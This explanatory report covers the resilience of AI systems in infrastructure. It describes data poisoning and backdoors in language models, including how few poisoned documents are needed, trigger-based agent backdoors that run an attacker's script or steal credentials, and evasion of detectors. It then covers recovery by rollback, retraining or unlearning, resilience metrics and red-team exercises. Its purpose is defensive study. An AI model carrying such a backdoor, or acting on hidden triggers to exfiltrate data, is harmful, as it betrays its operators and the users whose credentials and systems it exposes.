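A monitor and a fallback can keep a service running while its AI is producing wrong outputs, but eventually the operator has to decide whether to use the model again. If the cause was a false meter reading, engineers can correct the reading and the model will work as before. Data poisoning does more lasting damage because the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and the fault stays in the model's parameters after the attack ends.

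Suppose a weather service sends a status code with every temperature, and the code is normally 0. An attacker adds training records in which the code is 7 and demand is 20 MW too low. Training then changes the demand formula to

demand = 80 − 2 × temperature − 20 × *c*

where *c* is 1 if the code is 7 and 0 otherwise. At 10°C the model correctly forecasts 60 MW, until someone sends code 7 and the forecast drops to 40 MW. The extra term is a backdoor, and the code is its trigger. Other poisoning has no trigger and simply makes the model less accurate.

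### How poisoned data and models get in

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of what an attacker posts in comment sections would end up in a training set. They ran simulated comments through the tools developers use to extract and filter text.

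- About 3.4% of the web pages in their sample had comments.
- Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The success rate is probably too high, because it assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and some sites require an account or delete spam. Graf and colleagues ruled out poisoning through online adverts, because the content of adverts does not appear in the text that developers extract.

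Some people already deliberately feed bad data to AI developers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that do this, including Nepenthes, which traps web crawlers in a maze of pages. One Nepenthes page turned up in FineWeb, a public training set. Code from another tool, Poison Fountain, passed a standard filter 93.6% of the time, although about two-thirds of the code the researchers audited was defective.

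When a model retrains on an operator's own measurements, anyone who can alter those records can influence the next version, including a contractor who runs the meters or an intruder on the server that stores past readings. Eigner and colleagues cite successful poisoning experiments on industrial control systems. They also describe a risk in federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. A malicious participant can send harmful changes, and the others cannot inspect the data behind them.

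An operator can also download a model that already has a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that works normally until the system date is in 2026, when it also starts sending out login credentials. The attacker added the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

Vendor updates can introduce the same problem even when the vendor has no bad intent. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate one of these contractors and poison the examples. The vendor would then ship the poisoned model as a routine update, and every customer who installed it would get the backdoor.

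### How much poison does an attacker need?

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published evidence against the view that larger models are safer from data poisoning. That view follows from measuring poisoning as a percentage of the training data, as researchers used to do, because 0.1% of hundreds of billions of tokens is more text than most attackers could place.

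In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of some normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

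A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to corrupt a model of any size tested, but 250 were enough for all of them. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

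One possible reason is that clean records never contain code 7, so adding a million more would not correct the −20 in the demand formula. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution in a real language model.

The study does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model sabotage a power grid. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a summary of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more harmful backdoors harder to install. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting anything into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

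A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical notes, in which file paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. An agent used at that company would encounter this trigger in its normal work, without further action by the attacker.

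Each agent had 32 attempts at every request. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model did so for only 10.5% of requests. The poison amounted to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as in the 250 documents, and made up 0.1% of the training text. But the largest model still issued the command occasionally when the poison was only one token in 200,000.

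It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable in general. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company over another, and found that larger ones kept less of this preference after fine-tuning on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect's original strength, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The leading models are far larger than any in these studies.

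### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test cannot reveal a backdoor if none of its records cont
 the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

Adding more test records does little to expose a corrupted model's trigger. Suppose the trigger is a combination of three sensor readings, each of which independently takes the required value one time in 100. The combination occurs by chance once in a million records, so a test with 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of including it. If it did, the model would give one wrong answer in 10,000, which engineers would probably dismiss as ordinary error.

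A tester can also come close to the trigger and see nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that switched a model's answers from English to German, and phrases similar to the trigger rarely set it off. Nobody who tested the agent in *SilentCall* with a 2025 date would have seen it steal anything. A tester who thought to set the test computer's clock forward would expose that backdoor.

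#### What detection methods achieve

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Developers have to test such a scanner on many clean models as well as poisoned ones, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten has about a 35% chance of raising no false alarms in a test on ten clean models.

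Another method looks for the trigger in the model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. An attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it. In eight models trained that way, some parts still pointed to the trigger, but the method's overall ranking no longer put it first.

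Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a model that repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but they would still give an investigator a useful lead.

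An operator that trains its own model can also search the training data for poisoned examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes training a separate model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible while forgetting the clean examples, then using that model to help sort the data into poisoned and clean sets. The tests used images, so the method's value for meter readings is uncertain.

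The most practical check for a utility may be to compare the demand model with something the attacker could not have poisoned. Engineers could run a simple, fixed formula alongside the model and investigate whenever the two results differ by more than 10 MW. This would catch the code 7 backdoor the first time the attacker used it, but not before, and it would miss smaller errors.

### Restoring a server and restoring a model

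Replacing a poisoned model is harder at almost every step than recovering an ordinary server after an intrusion. To recover a server, the security team wipes the machine, reinstalls its software from the vendor's signed copies, restores its data from a backup and then fixes the flaw the intruder used.

| | Ordinary server | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the damage is | In files or settings the intruder changed | Spread through numbers that training produced |
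| Clean reference | The vendor's signed software | Possibly none, if every saved copy learned from poisoned data |
| How to check the result | Compare each file's digital fingerprint with the vendor's | Test how the model behaves, which can miss a trigger |
| What to fix | A software flaw or a stolen password | A source of data that may still be sending false records |
| After the repair | The software works as before | A retrained model gives different answers and needs new tests |

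The difference from conventional IT is smaller in some cases. If an intruder has only replaced the model file, staff can restore the signed original, as they would with any program. Conventional servers can also have tainted backups or databases full of false records. But a team can usually reinstall a server's software without knowing when the attack began, whereas after a model is poisoned, it needs that date to work out which copies and records it can trust.

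### A model poisoned for 35 days

Suppose a utility trains its demand model further every night on that day's records and keeps each night's copy of the model for 30 days. The records come from a contractor. On day 10, an attacker on the contractor's server starts adding 50 false records a day, which show demand 10 MW too low in freezing weather. On day 45, during a cold spell, an engineer notices that the forecasts are 10 MW below the power flowing through the substations.

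| Model copies from | State | Still available on day 45? |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 9 | Clean | No |
| Days 10 to 14 | Tainted | No |
| Days 15 to 44 | Tainted | Yes |

To contain the damage, the utility switches to its fallback, such as forecasting demand from similar past days. It also stops the nightly training, which would otherwise feed the model more poisoned data, and cuts off the contractor's data. It must also turn off the automatic deletion of old copies, or the system will delete the day 15 copy, the least tainted one, the next night. Investigators need the copies, records and logs unaltered.

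To find when the corruption began, the engineers compare the contractor's records with readings from the substations' own meters. If the attacker has added false records every day since the start, they can check a day in the middle, discard half the range and repeat, which finds the first bad day out of 45 in at most six checks. An attacker who paused for a week would make this shortcut unreliable, so it is safer to have a program check every day. If the first false record is from day 10 but the contractor's login records show that the intruder had access from day 7, the utility should also distrust days 7 to 9.

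**Choosing a restore point.** The day 15 copy learned from only six days of poisoned data, but at 50 false records a day, that makes 300. If 250 are enough to teach this model the error, the copy is already corrupted. Research on language models suggests that 250 could be enough, though nobody has shown that the same number applies to a demand forecaster.

Keeping copies for 36 days would have saved one clean model, from day 9. No fixed period is always long enough, because the operator does not know how long an attacker will go unnoticed. The utility can still recover a trustworthy model if it kept either the model its supplier first installed, which is clean but out of date, or several years of raw records. With the records, it can train a new model on everything up to day 6 and fill in the later days from the substation meters.

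### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

A rollback restores an older copy of the model. Full retraining builds a new model from scratch without the poisoned records. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular records from the existing model, with much less computation than full retraining. The table uses an assumed time of 20 hours for full retraining on the utility's server.

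| | Computing time | What it needs | Evidence that it removes poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes | A copy older than the poisoning | Certain, if the copy really is clean |
| Full retraining | 20 hours | Nearly all of the poisoned records | Strong, if engineers find all the poison |
| Unlearning | Up to 2 hours | Usually most of the poisoned records | Mixed, and mostly from small models |

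After a rollback, the model lacks everything it learned since the old copy was saved. The utility can correct this by training the old copy further on records it has checked, but if it uses the contractor's original records, it will poison the model again.

Full retraining has a similar weakness. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of a model's training images, then removed 80% of the manipulated images and retrained from scratch. The harmful effects remained. In a set of 50,000 images, that means 100 manipulated ones were enough to corrupt the new model. An operator that can't separate good records from bad ones should therefore discard everything from the suspect source, even if it loses a lot of good data.

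#### Why unlearning often fails

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. The conditions were favorable, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method matched retraining across all the kinds of poison.

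One kind of poison, meant to make the image classifier worse in general, lowered its accuracy to 81.7%. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2%. The simplest repair, further training on clean images, recovered most of the loss, reaching 87.7%. The same method typically failed against poison aimed at particular images. Two other methods left the classifier with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten categories.

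Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples shift a model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the shift takes more computing. They also seem to shift it in a direction that clean examples do not affect. The demand formula is an extreme case of this, because *c* is 0 in every clean record, so the number −20 has no effect on the error and training never changes it. A large language model uses the same numbers for many purposes, and clean training can slowly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues observed this weakening, but its speed varied and they could not explain why.

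Other results are more encouraging:

- One method that Goel and colleagues tested weakens the numbers in a model that matter most to the known bad examples. It removed a backdoor when engineers had found only 10% of the poison, but it also lowered accuracy and failed completely against deliberately mislabelled images. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% with an improved version.
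- A method in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) cut a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to about 10% on two small sets of images, the same as retraining.
- Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, removed backdoors from an agent without knowing their triggers. They first installed a backdoor of their own, which erased about 56% of the original ones, and then trained the agent to ignore the new trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, this left the original backdoor working less than 5% of the time.

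The last method may be the most useful for an operator that has downloaded a model and suspects a backdoor. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and still found traces of the original trigger after the repair. In some cases the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action, so a defender should choose a harmless action. The experiment also did not include backdoors designed to resist removal. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can adapt to this kind of defence by designing poison that makes unlearning slow and computationally demanding.

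Unlearning results vary so much with the kind of attack, as *MUBox* (2025) also found, that an operator cannot rely on unlearning without knowing what the attacker did. For a demand forecaster that takes 20 hours to retrain, saving 18 hours does not justify the uncertainty about whether unlearning worked. With a large language model, the operator usually has neither the data nor the computers to retrain it, but can go back to an earlier version, switch to another model or wait for the supplier to fix it. If none of these is possible, the operator can try to repair the model and use it only for advice that staff check.

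### Testing the replacement

The engineers should test the new model on data the attacker could not have touched. At −5°C the true demand is 90 MW, but the contractor's false records show 80 MW. If the engineers tested on those records, the poisoned model would appear perfect and the clean one would appear to be wrong by 10 MW, so they would reject the clean one. Readings from the substation meters are safer to test on.

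They should also test the new model under the conditions the attacker chose, in this case freezing weather. If the attack involved a trigger, they can try that trigger and variations on it. Passing these tests shows that the known attack no longer works, but the attacker may have installed a second backdoor, so the fixed formula should keep running beside the new model.

The utility can then bring the model back in stages. For the first two weeks, the model makes hourly forecasts that nobody uses, and engineers compare all 336 of them with actual demand. If the weather stays mild, they can also test the model on records from past cold spells. Dispatchers then use the forecasts as advice alongside the fallback, and the model feeds other software directly only after that stage. Nightly training should resume last because the attacker used it to corrupt the model. Waiting a week between collecting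 records and training on them would give staff time to check the records, but the model would adapt more slowly.

Each stage prolongs the use of the fallback, which may be less accurate or need more staff. If a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate and has too few nurses to do that work instead, it might reasonably shorten the first stage. It should not skip the test on independent data, which may take only a few hours.

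### What to keep before an attack

Recovery in the example depends on whether the utility kept old copies of the model and records. Keeping nightly copies for 30 days and monthly ones for two years requires storing 54 copies. Even for a model with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Some of the copies should be kept offline, where an intruder cannot alter them.

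Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it. The utility can use this record to find and remove everything the contractor has supplied since day 7. Otherwise, it may have to throw away all the data from that period. *Anti-AI in the Wild* concludes that developers of language models also need to check the source or correctness of their data, because filters that judge surface quality let defective material through. Data with a known source can still be false, because a trusted meter may be broken or under an attacker's control.

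A digital signature on a model file shows that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it. Checking it would expose a model that an attacker had swapped on a download site. The signature gives no protection if an attacker poisoned the training data, because the supplier will sign the poisoned model without knowing. Operators should also ask what data the supplier used and how the supplier checked it.

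An inventory of AI components, the first step in Shelby's framework, should also record each model's version and the models and data it was built from. Suppose a hospital group runs 40 AI products from 25 vendors, and researchers find a backdoor in a popular open-weight model that three of those products use. With a good inventory, staff can identify the three products within minutes instead of having to ask all 25 vendors, some of which may not know which model their product started from. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to find out.

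## How can resilience be measured and tested?

A utility may have a fallback, saved copies of its model and staff who can run the plant by hand, but not know how well they would work in an attack. To measure this, engineers usually start by plotting the level of service over time. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the method to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues on how communities withstand earthquakes. Many researchers call the plot a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the plot records performance, from which engineers have to infer resilience.

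### Lost service

The usual measure of the damage is the area between the normal level of service and the actual level:

lost service = ∫ (normal level − actual level) dt

If the level is a share of normal output and time is in hours, the result is in hours of full service.

Suppose attackers hit two water plants. Plant A drops to 60% of normal output for two hours, which loses the equivalent of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 hours of normal output. It then recovers steadily over the next four hours. The shortfall averages 20% during the recovery, so the plant loses another 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 hours, for a total of 1.6. Plant B stops completely for one hour and then returns to normal, so it loses 1.0 hour.

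Engineers often turn the area into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the service delivered by the service expected, as in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026). *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of score for simulated mobile networks run by AI, and requires at least 0.85. The score depends heavily on the period it covers. Over the eight hours after the attack, plant A scores 0.80 and fails. Over 24 hours it scores 0.93 and passes, although the attack and the recovery were the same. An operator should therefore set the period before the test.

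The normal level also needs some thought, because it is rarely constant. If a town uses only 40% as much water at night as during the day, an attack that limits the plant to 40% of its daytime output causes no shortage until morning.

### A minimum level and a time limit

Many towns would prefer plant A even though plant B has the better score, because at 60% output a utility can still supply the hospital and ask factories to wait. At zero, the pipes may lose pressure and the water may become unsafe. *RESMETRIC* (2025) points out that a deep, short drop can have the same area as a shallow, long one. One remedy it describes is to choose a minimum level and measure how long the service stays below it.

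| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | 1.6 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Lowest level | 60% | 0% |
| Time below 50% | None | 1 hour |
| Time below 90% | 5 hours | 1 hour |

A utility might require at least 50% of normal output at all times and a return to at least 90% within six hours. Plant A meets both conditions, but plant B fails the first. The time limit is necessary because a plant that supplied 70% for three days would never fall below the minimum but would lose the equivalent of 21.6 hours of normal output.

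The right limits depend on the service. A bank's customers might prefer a one-hour stop to six hours in which some payments fail. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, also lists rates among the common measures. Plant A's recovery rate is ten percentage points an hour, which helps the utility tell customers when to expect full service.

Comparing two plants is fair only if they faced the same attack. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) warns that the area measure mixes the system's resilience with the intensity of the attack. Plant A may have lost more because a skilled group spent months preparing, while plant B was attacked by a careless amateur. Real attacks don't repeat, but engineers can run the same simulation with and without an attack.

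### The grid assistant in a simulated attack

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI to be robust but does not give detailed methods for measuring robustness, so Tjhay and colleagues proposed some and tried them on a grid assistant. They ran the tests in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator, using an existing assistant model that comes with it and a standard test network with 14 connection points. They averaged the results over 35 runs, each simulating up to four weeks of grid operation in five-minute steps.

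They falsified only the readings the assistant received, so the simulated grid's actual state changed only when the assistant acted on those readings. The false readings came from three programs.

| Program | What it does to the readings |
|---|---|
| Random faults | At each step, it starts a new fault in one reading with a set probability, from 20% to 100%. A fifth of the faults replace the reading with zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. A fault lasts half an hour on average. |
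| Gradient attacker | At every step, it shifts the readings to make the assistant's best action look less attractive. It works out the shifts by nudging each reading and observing the assistant's response. |
| Trained attacker | It learns by trial and error when to attack. It can replace up to three readings with zero or a huge number, or shift the readings slightly to steer the assistant towards a particular action. |

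The gradient attacker could change each reading by at most 10%, a limit taken from earlier research that found a grid's state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. The same limit applied to the trained attacker's slight shifts, but not to its zeros and huge numbers.

#### What they measured

For robustness, Tjhay and colleagues compared the assistant's performance with and without false readings. The simulator gives the assistant a score at each step, called the reward, and the basic measure is the total reward lost:

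reward lost = Σ Rᵤ − Σ Rₚ

where Rᵤ is the reward at a step with true readings and Rₚ is the reward with false ones. They also counted the steps before the grid failed and the decisions that changed, and scored how similar each changed decision was to the original, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Another measure, reward per action, detects an assistant that keeps the grid running only by switching lines far more often than necessary.

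The resilience measures were the area between the two reward curves, the time from the start of a drop to its lowest point, and the time from there to the highest point afterwards. Another measure compared the state of the grid with what it would have been without the false readings. The assistant did not learn during these tests, so "recovered" means that its later actions undid the effects of earlier ones.

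#### What they found

The assistant coped well with random faults and the gradient attacker. In most of these tests, it kept more than 90% of its total reward and survived more than 90% as long as usual, but it did worse when a new random fault started at every step. Random faults also made it take many more actions to earn the same reward.

The trained attacker reduced total reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30% of normal. At that level, a grid that the assistant would otherwise have kept running for 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, would fail within about 25 hours.

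| | Random faults, 20% | Random faults, 40% | Random faults, 100% | Gradient attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 14.8 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed decisions to the originals | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47.4 | 145.9 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 109.3 |

Even the trained attacker left about 95% of decisions unchanged. But it selected when to attack, and a few wrong actions on an overloaded grid can do more damage than many on a lightly loaded one. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that 95% figure even if the assistant had caused a blackout.

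The area is also misleading here because it makes random faults at 40% look worse than the trained attacker, although the assistant survived the random faults but not the attacker. One possible reason is that there are no further rewards to compare once the grid fails, so the measurement ends early in the worst case. The area also doesn't rise steadily with the number of random faults, which suggests that 35 runs are too few for a stable figure.

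Recovery time depended on whether it was measured by reward or by the state of the grid. On average, the assistant's reward took 35 to 40 hours to fall to its lowest point and another 33 to 44 hours to recover, with little difference between the attackers. The state of the grid took an average of 88 hours to recover from the trained attacker, compared with 24 to 38 hours for the others. After the trained attacker's attacks, the assistant could apparently earn good rewards again long before the grid returned to the state it would have been in without them.

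Tjhay and colleagues also checked which readings changed the assistant's decision most often when the gradient attacker altered them. These were several power-line readings and the demand at one substation. This may be the most useful result for operators, who could protect those meters first.

#### How much the simulation can tell an operator

A 14-point network is a simple approximation of a power grid, and another assistant might withstand the attacks better or worse. The trained attacker practised against the assistant itself, which a real attacker could do only with a copy of the assistant and a good model of the grid. A control room would probably reject a line flow of zero or a million megawatts, and the results combine the damage from those readings with the damage from the slight shifts.

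In other ways the test was too easy. Liu and colleagues showed that false readings of any size can pass the standard check if they agree with each other, so the 10% limit is not a true ceiling. The simulation also had no dispatcher, who might have refused the worst recommendations or accepted them all. An operator cannot learn which from this test.

This gap between simulation and practice is common. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) notes that researchers usually demonstrate such AI in simulated conditions, whereas in a real emergency its inputs may be late, incomplete or false. Tjhay and colleagues left it to future work with grid operators to decide what results would be good enough to certify an assistant as safe.

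### When the model itself has to adapt

The assistant in that experiment would be just as vulnerable to the same attack the next day. Dai and colleagues want developers to measure how quickly they can update a model after a new kind of attack appears, which the paper calls adversarial resilience. Its definition limits the model's error in each of four situations. The example below uses invented figures for a model that detects faulty pumps from vibration readings. A new attack appears on day 0, and the developers have seven days to respond.

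| Error on | When | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks already known | Day 0 | δₖ = 5% | 4% |
| All attacks, including the new one | Day 0 | δᵤ = 20% | 18% |
| All attacks, including the new one | Day 7 | δₖ = 5% | 5% |
| Unaltered readings | Throughout | δ꜀ = 2% | 3% after the update |

The limit for a new attack is looser because nobody could train the model against it. After the time allowed, which Dai and colleagues write as Δt, the model must handle the new attack as well as it handles the old ones. This model does, but it fails the test because the update made it worse on ordinary readings. Without the condition on ordinary readings, developers could pass by producing a model that calls nearly every pump faulty.

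The time limit starts when the attacker first uses the new attack, even if nobody notices. In the earlier example of the poisoned demand model, the engineers took 35 days to notice, so they would have missed a seven-day limit before they started work. Dai and colleagues also propose an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the time limit starts when the defenders learn how the attack works. An operator that reads "recovers within seven days" in a supplier's brochure should ask when the seven days start.

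Measured resilience also depends on how engineers combine errors from different attacks. A model with a 2% error rate against nine attacks and 82% against a tenth has an average error rate of 10%. An attacker who discovers the tenth will keep using it, so Dai and colleagues consider the worst-case error, here 82%, more realistic for security than the average.

The definition is hard to meet. During an attack, the defenders see the altered reading but usually not the true one or the right answer, so they have little to train on. They may also have only a few examples, while current methods need many. Training on the new attack can weaken the model's resistance to old ones. An attacker who knows that the model learns from recent readings can also poison them. For infrastructure, seven days may be too short to test an update properly. The operator then needs a fallback in the meantime, which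 the definition does not cover.

### Fault injection, red teams and exercises

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes an 800-second test on a vehicle. The researchers simulated malware that prevented the engine's cooling fan from switching off, while defensive software monitored the coolant temperature for anything abnormal. They compared fuel efficiency with and without the attack. They didn't need real malware, because they were testing the response to its effects.

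A utility could do the same with the grid assistant, preferably in a simulator with real dispatchers. The time limits here come from the earlier example, where an overloaded line disconnects after ten minutes.

| Injected fault | What to measure | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops responding | Time until the dispatcher has carried out another action | It takes more than ten minutes |
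| The reading for one line freezes at 90 MW | Time until someone notices | The true flow passes 100 MW first |
| The assistant recommends an action that would overload a line | Whether the monitor or the dispatcher rejects it | The action goes ahead |

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for tests of this kind on AI agents, covering rare events, corrupted inputs, adversarial prompts and failures of the agents' tools. It proposes a shared set of faults with separate modules for each field, so that engineers can compare the remaining risk in a power grid with that in a drone. No such common test exists yet, and it would be hard to judge when faults in different fields are equally severe.

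#### Two organisations, one red team

A fault-injection test covers only the faults that engineers think of. In a red-team test, specialists attack an organisation with its permission and look for their own way in. In August 2026 CISA published the results of two such tests, one on a provider of government services and the other on a water utility. CISA had run both at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

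CISA's red team entered the government body through a web application that still had default passwords. It then sent convincing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the real alarms were lost among thousands of false ones and that nobody responded. The testers eventually read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it.

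At the water utility, staff spotted the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which stopped the first intrusion. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* explains that the testers then continued from an assumed foothold inside the network and found weaknesses in how the utility managed accounts and cloud access. They eventually controlled the Windows domain, the system that manages accounts and permissions, at both organisations.

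Both organisations failed by that last measure. Judged by their response to the first intrusion, one did very well and the other did nothing. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) bases its headline on that response. An operator needs to do well on both measures, since a fast response does not fix weak account settings, and an attacker who arrives by another route may never trigger the first alarm. The tests are weaker evidence about resilience in the wider sense, because the published findings mainly concern business systems and the cloud, not how much water the utility could have supplied.

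#### Practising with other organisations

Exercises test people and plans. GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, takes place every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They spent two days responding to a simulated combination of cyber and physical attacks, and executives then met for a day of discussion.

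The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which runs the exercise through its information-sharing centre, released the lessons in March 2026. According to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, the recommendations include that military bases and power companies should develop a shared understanding of how much electricity the bases need, and that the organisations that coordinate the grid should communicate better with the industry's senior leadership. A test of a single model or network would probably not have revealed either problem.

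However, taking part in an exercise does not prove readiness, and an exercise with 370 organisations cannot examine each one closely. Kathy Hsu similarly argues in the FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that completing an assessment does not establish that today's defences and response procedures will work together. Hsu wants agencies and operators to agree on criteria for exercises. A useful criterion would be one that a participant can fail, such as restoring supply to the hospital by hand within an hour.

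### Why a good score can mislead

Engineers need repeatable tests to know whether a change has helped, but real attackers adapt. Scripted attacks are repeatable but imitate attackers poorly, and nobody can reproduce what creative human testers did. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and suggests training an AI attacker against an AI defender in a simulation. The attacker that Tjhay and colleagues trained is a later example, and its results differ so much from those of random faults that testing with faults alone looks inadequate. Even a trained attacker can use only the actions its designers gave it, so an operator with the budget should use human testers too.

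Rare events also provide little data. To be 95% confident that a fallback fails less than 1% of the time, a utility would need 299 tests with no failures, all under conditions that resemble the real emergency. Few utilities can rehearse a blackout that many times. They can test individual parts more often, for example by starting the backup pump every week, but these tests may miss problems in how the parts work together.

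Average loss can hide the worst event. Suppose 99 simulated attacks each interrupt service for 0.1 hours and one interrupts it for 50. The average is only 0.6 hours. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) reports the full distribution of losses as well as the average, which would reveal the 50-hour interruption. Grid operators already go further. *Assured autonomy* (2025) explains that they run the grid to stay within fixed limits during each of a defined set of adverse events, rather than to do well on average.

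Combining several functions into one score causes a similar problem. The vehicle researchers square the scores, average them and take the square root (the root mean square). A vehicle that scores 1 for driving and 0 for braking therefore gets √((1² + 0²)/2) ≈ 0.71, a fairly high score even though it cannot stop. Their method lets engineers give important functions more weight, but a separate minimum for each function is safer.

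A system can also keep performing well during an attack through luck. Electricity output from the Polish wind and solar farms would have looked normal on a performance curve throughout the December 2025 attack, although the attackers had enough access to threaten it. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) distinguishes between the outcome of a disruption, which the curve shows, and how the system dealt with it. After an incident, investigators should also ask what the attackers could have done and which precautions actually stopped them.

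Finally, a service can be less resilient even if its AI model scores better in tests. Suppose one utility's assistant fails on 1% of days, but each failure interrupts supply for ten hours because nobody has practised working without it. Another utility's assistant fails on 5% of days, but its dispatchers take over within half an hour, so the utility loses fewer hours of supply overall.

| Over 1,000 days | First utility | Second utility |
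|---|---|---|
| Failures of the assistant | 10 | 50 |
| Interruption per failure | 10 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Total interruption | 100 hours | 25 hours |

The second utility has the worse model but a quarter of the interruptions. The first utility could cut its 100 hours to five if its dispatchers learned to take over as quickly as the second's. If it had to choose between a better model and more practice for its dispatchers, a benchmark of the model alone would wrongly favor the better model.

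## What do laws and standards require?

Better AI models and well-practised staff both shorten interruptions, but they fall under different laws. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, while continuity laws require operators to keep their services running, whatever technology they use. As Shelby points out, a firm can satisfy every rule about its AI model and still have no way to work without it. The departments that handle the two sets of rules are usually separate and rarely share a list of what the firm depends on.

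### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

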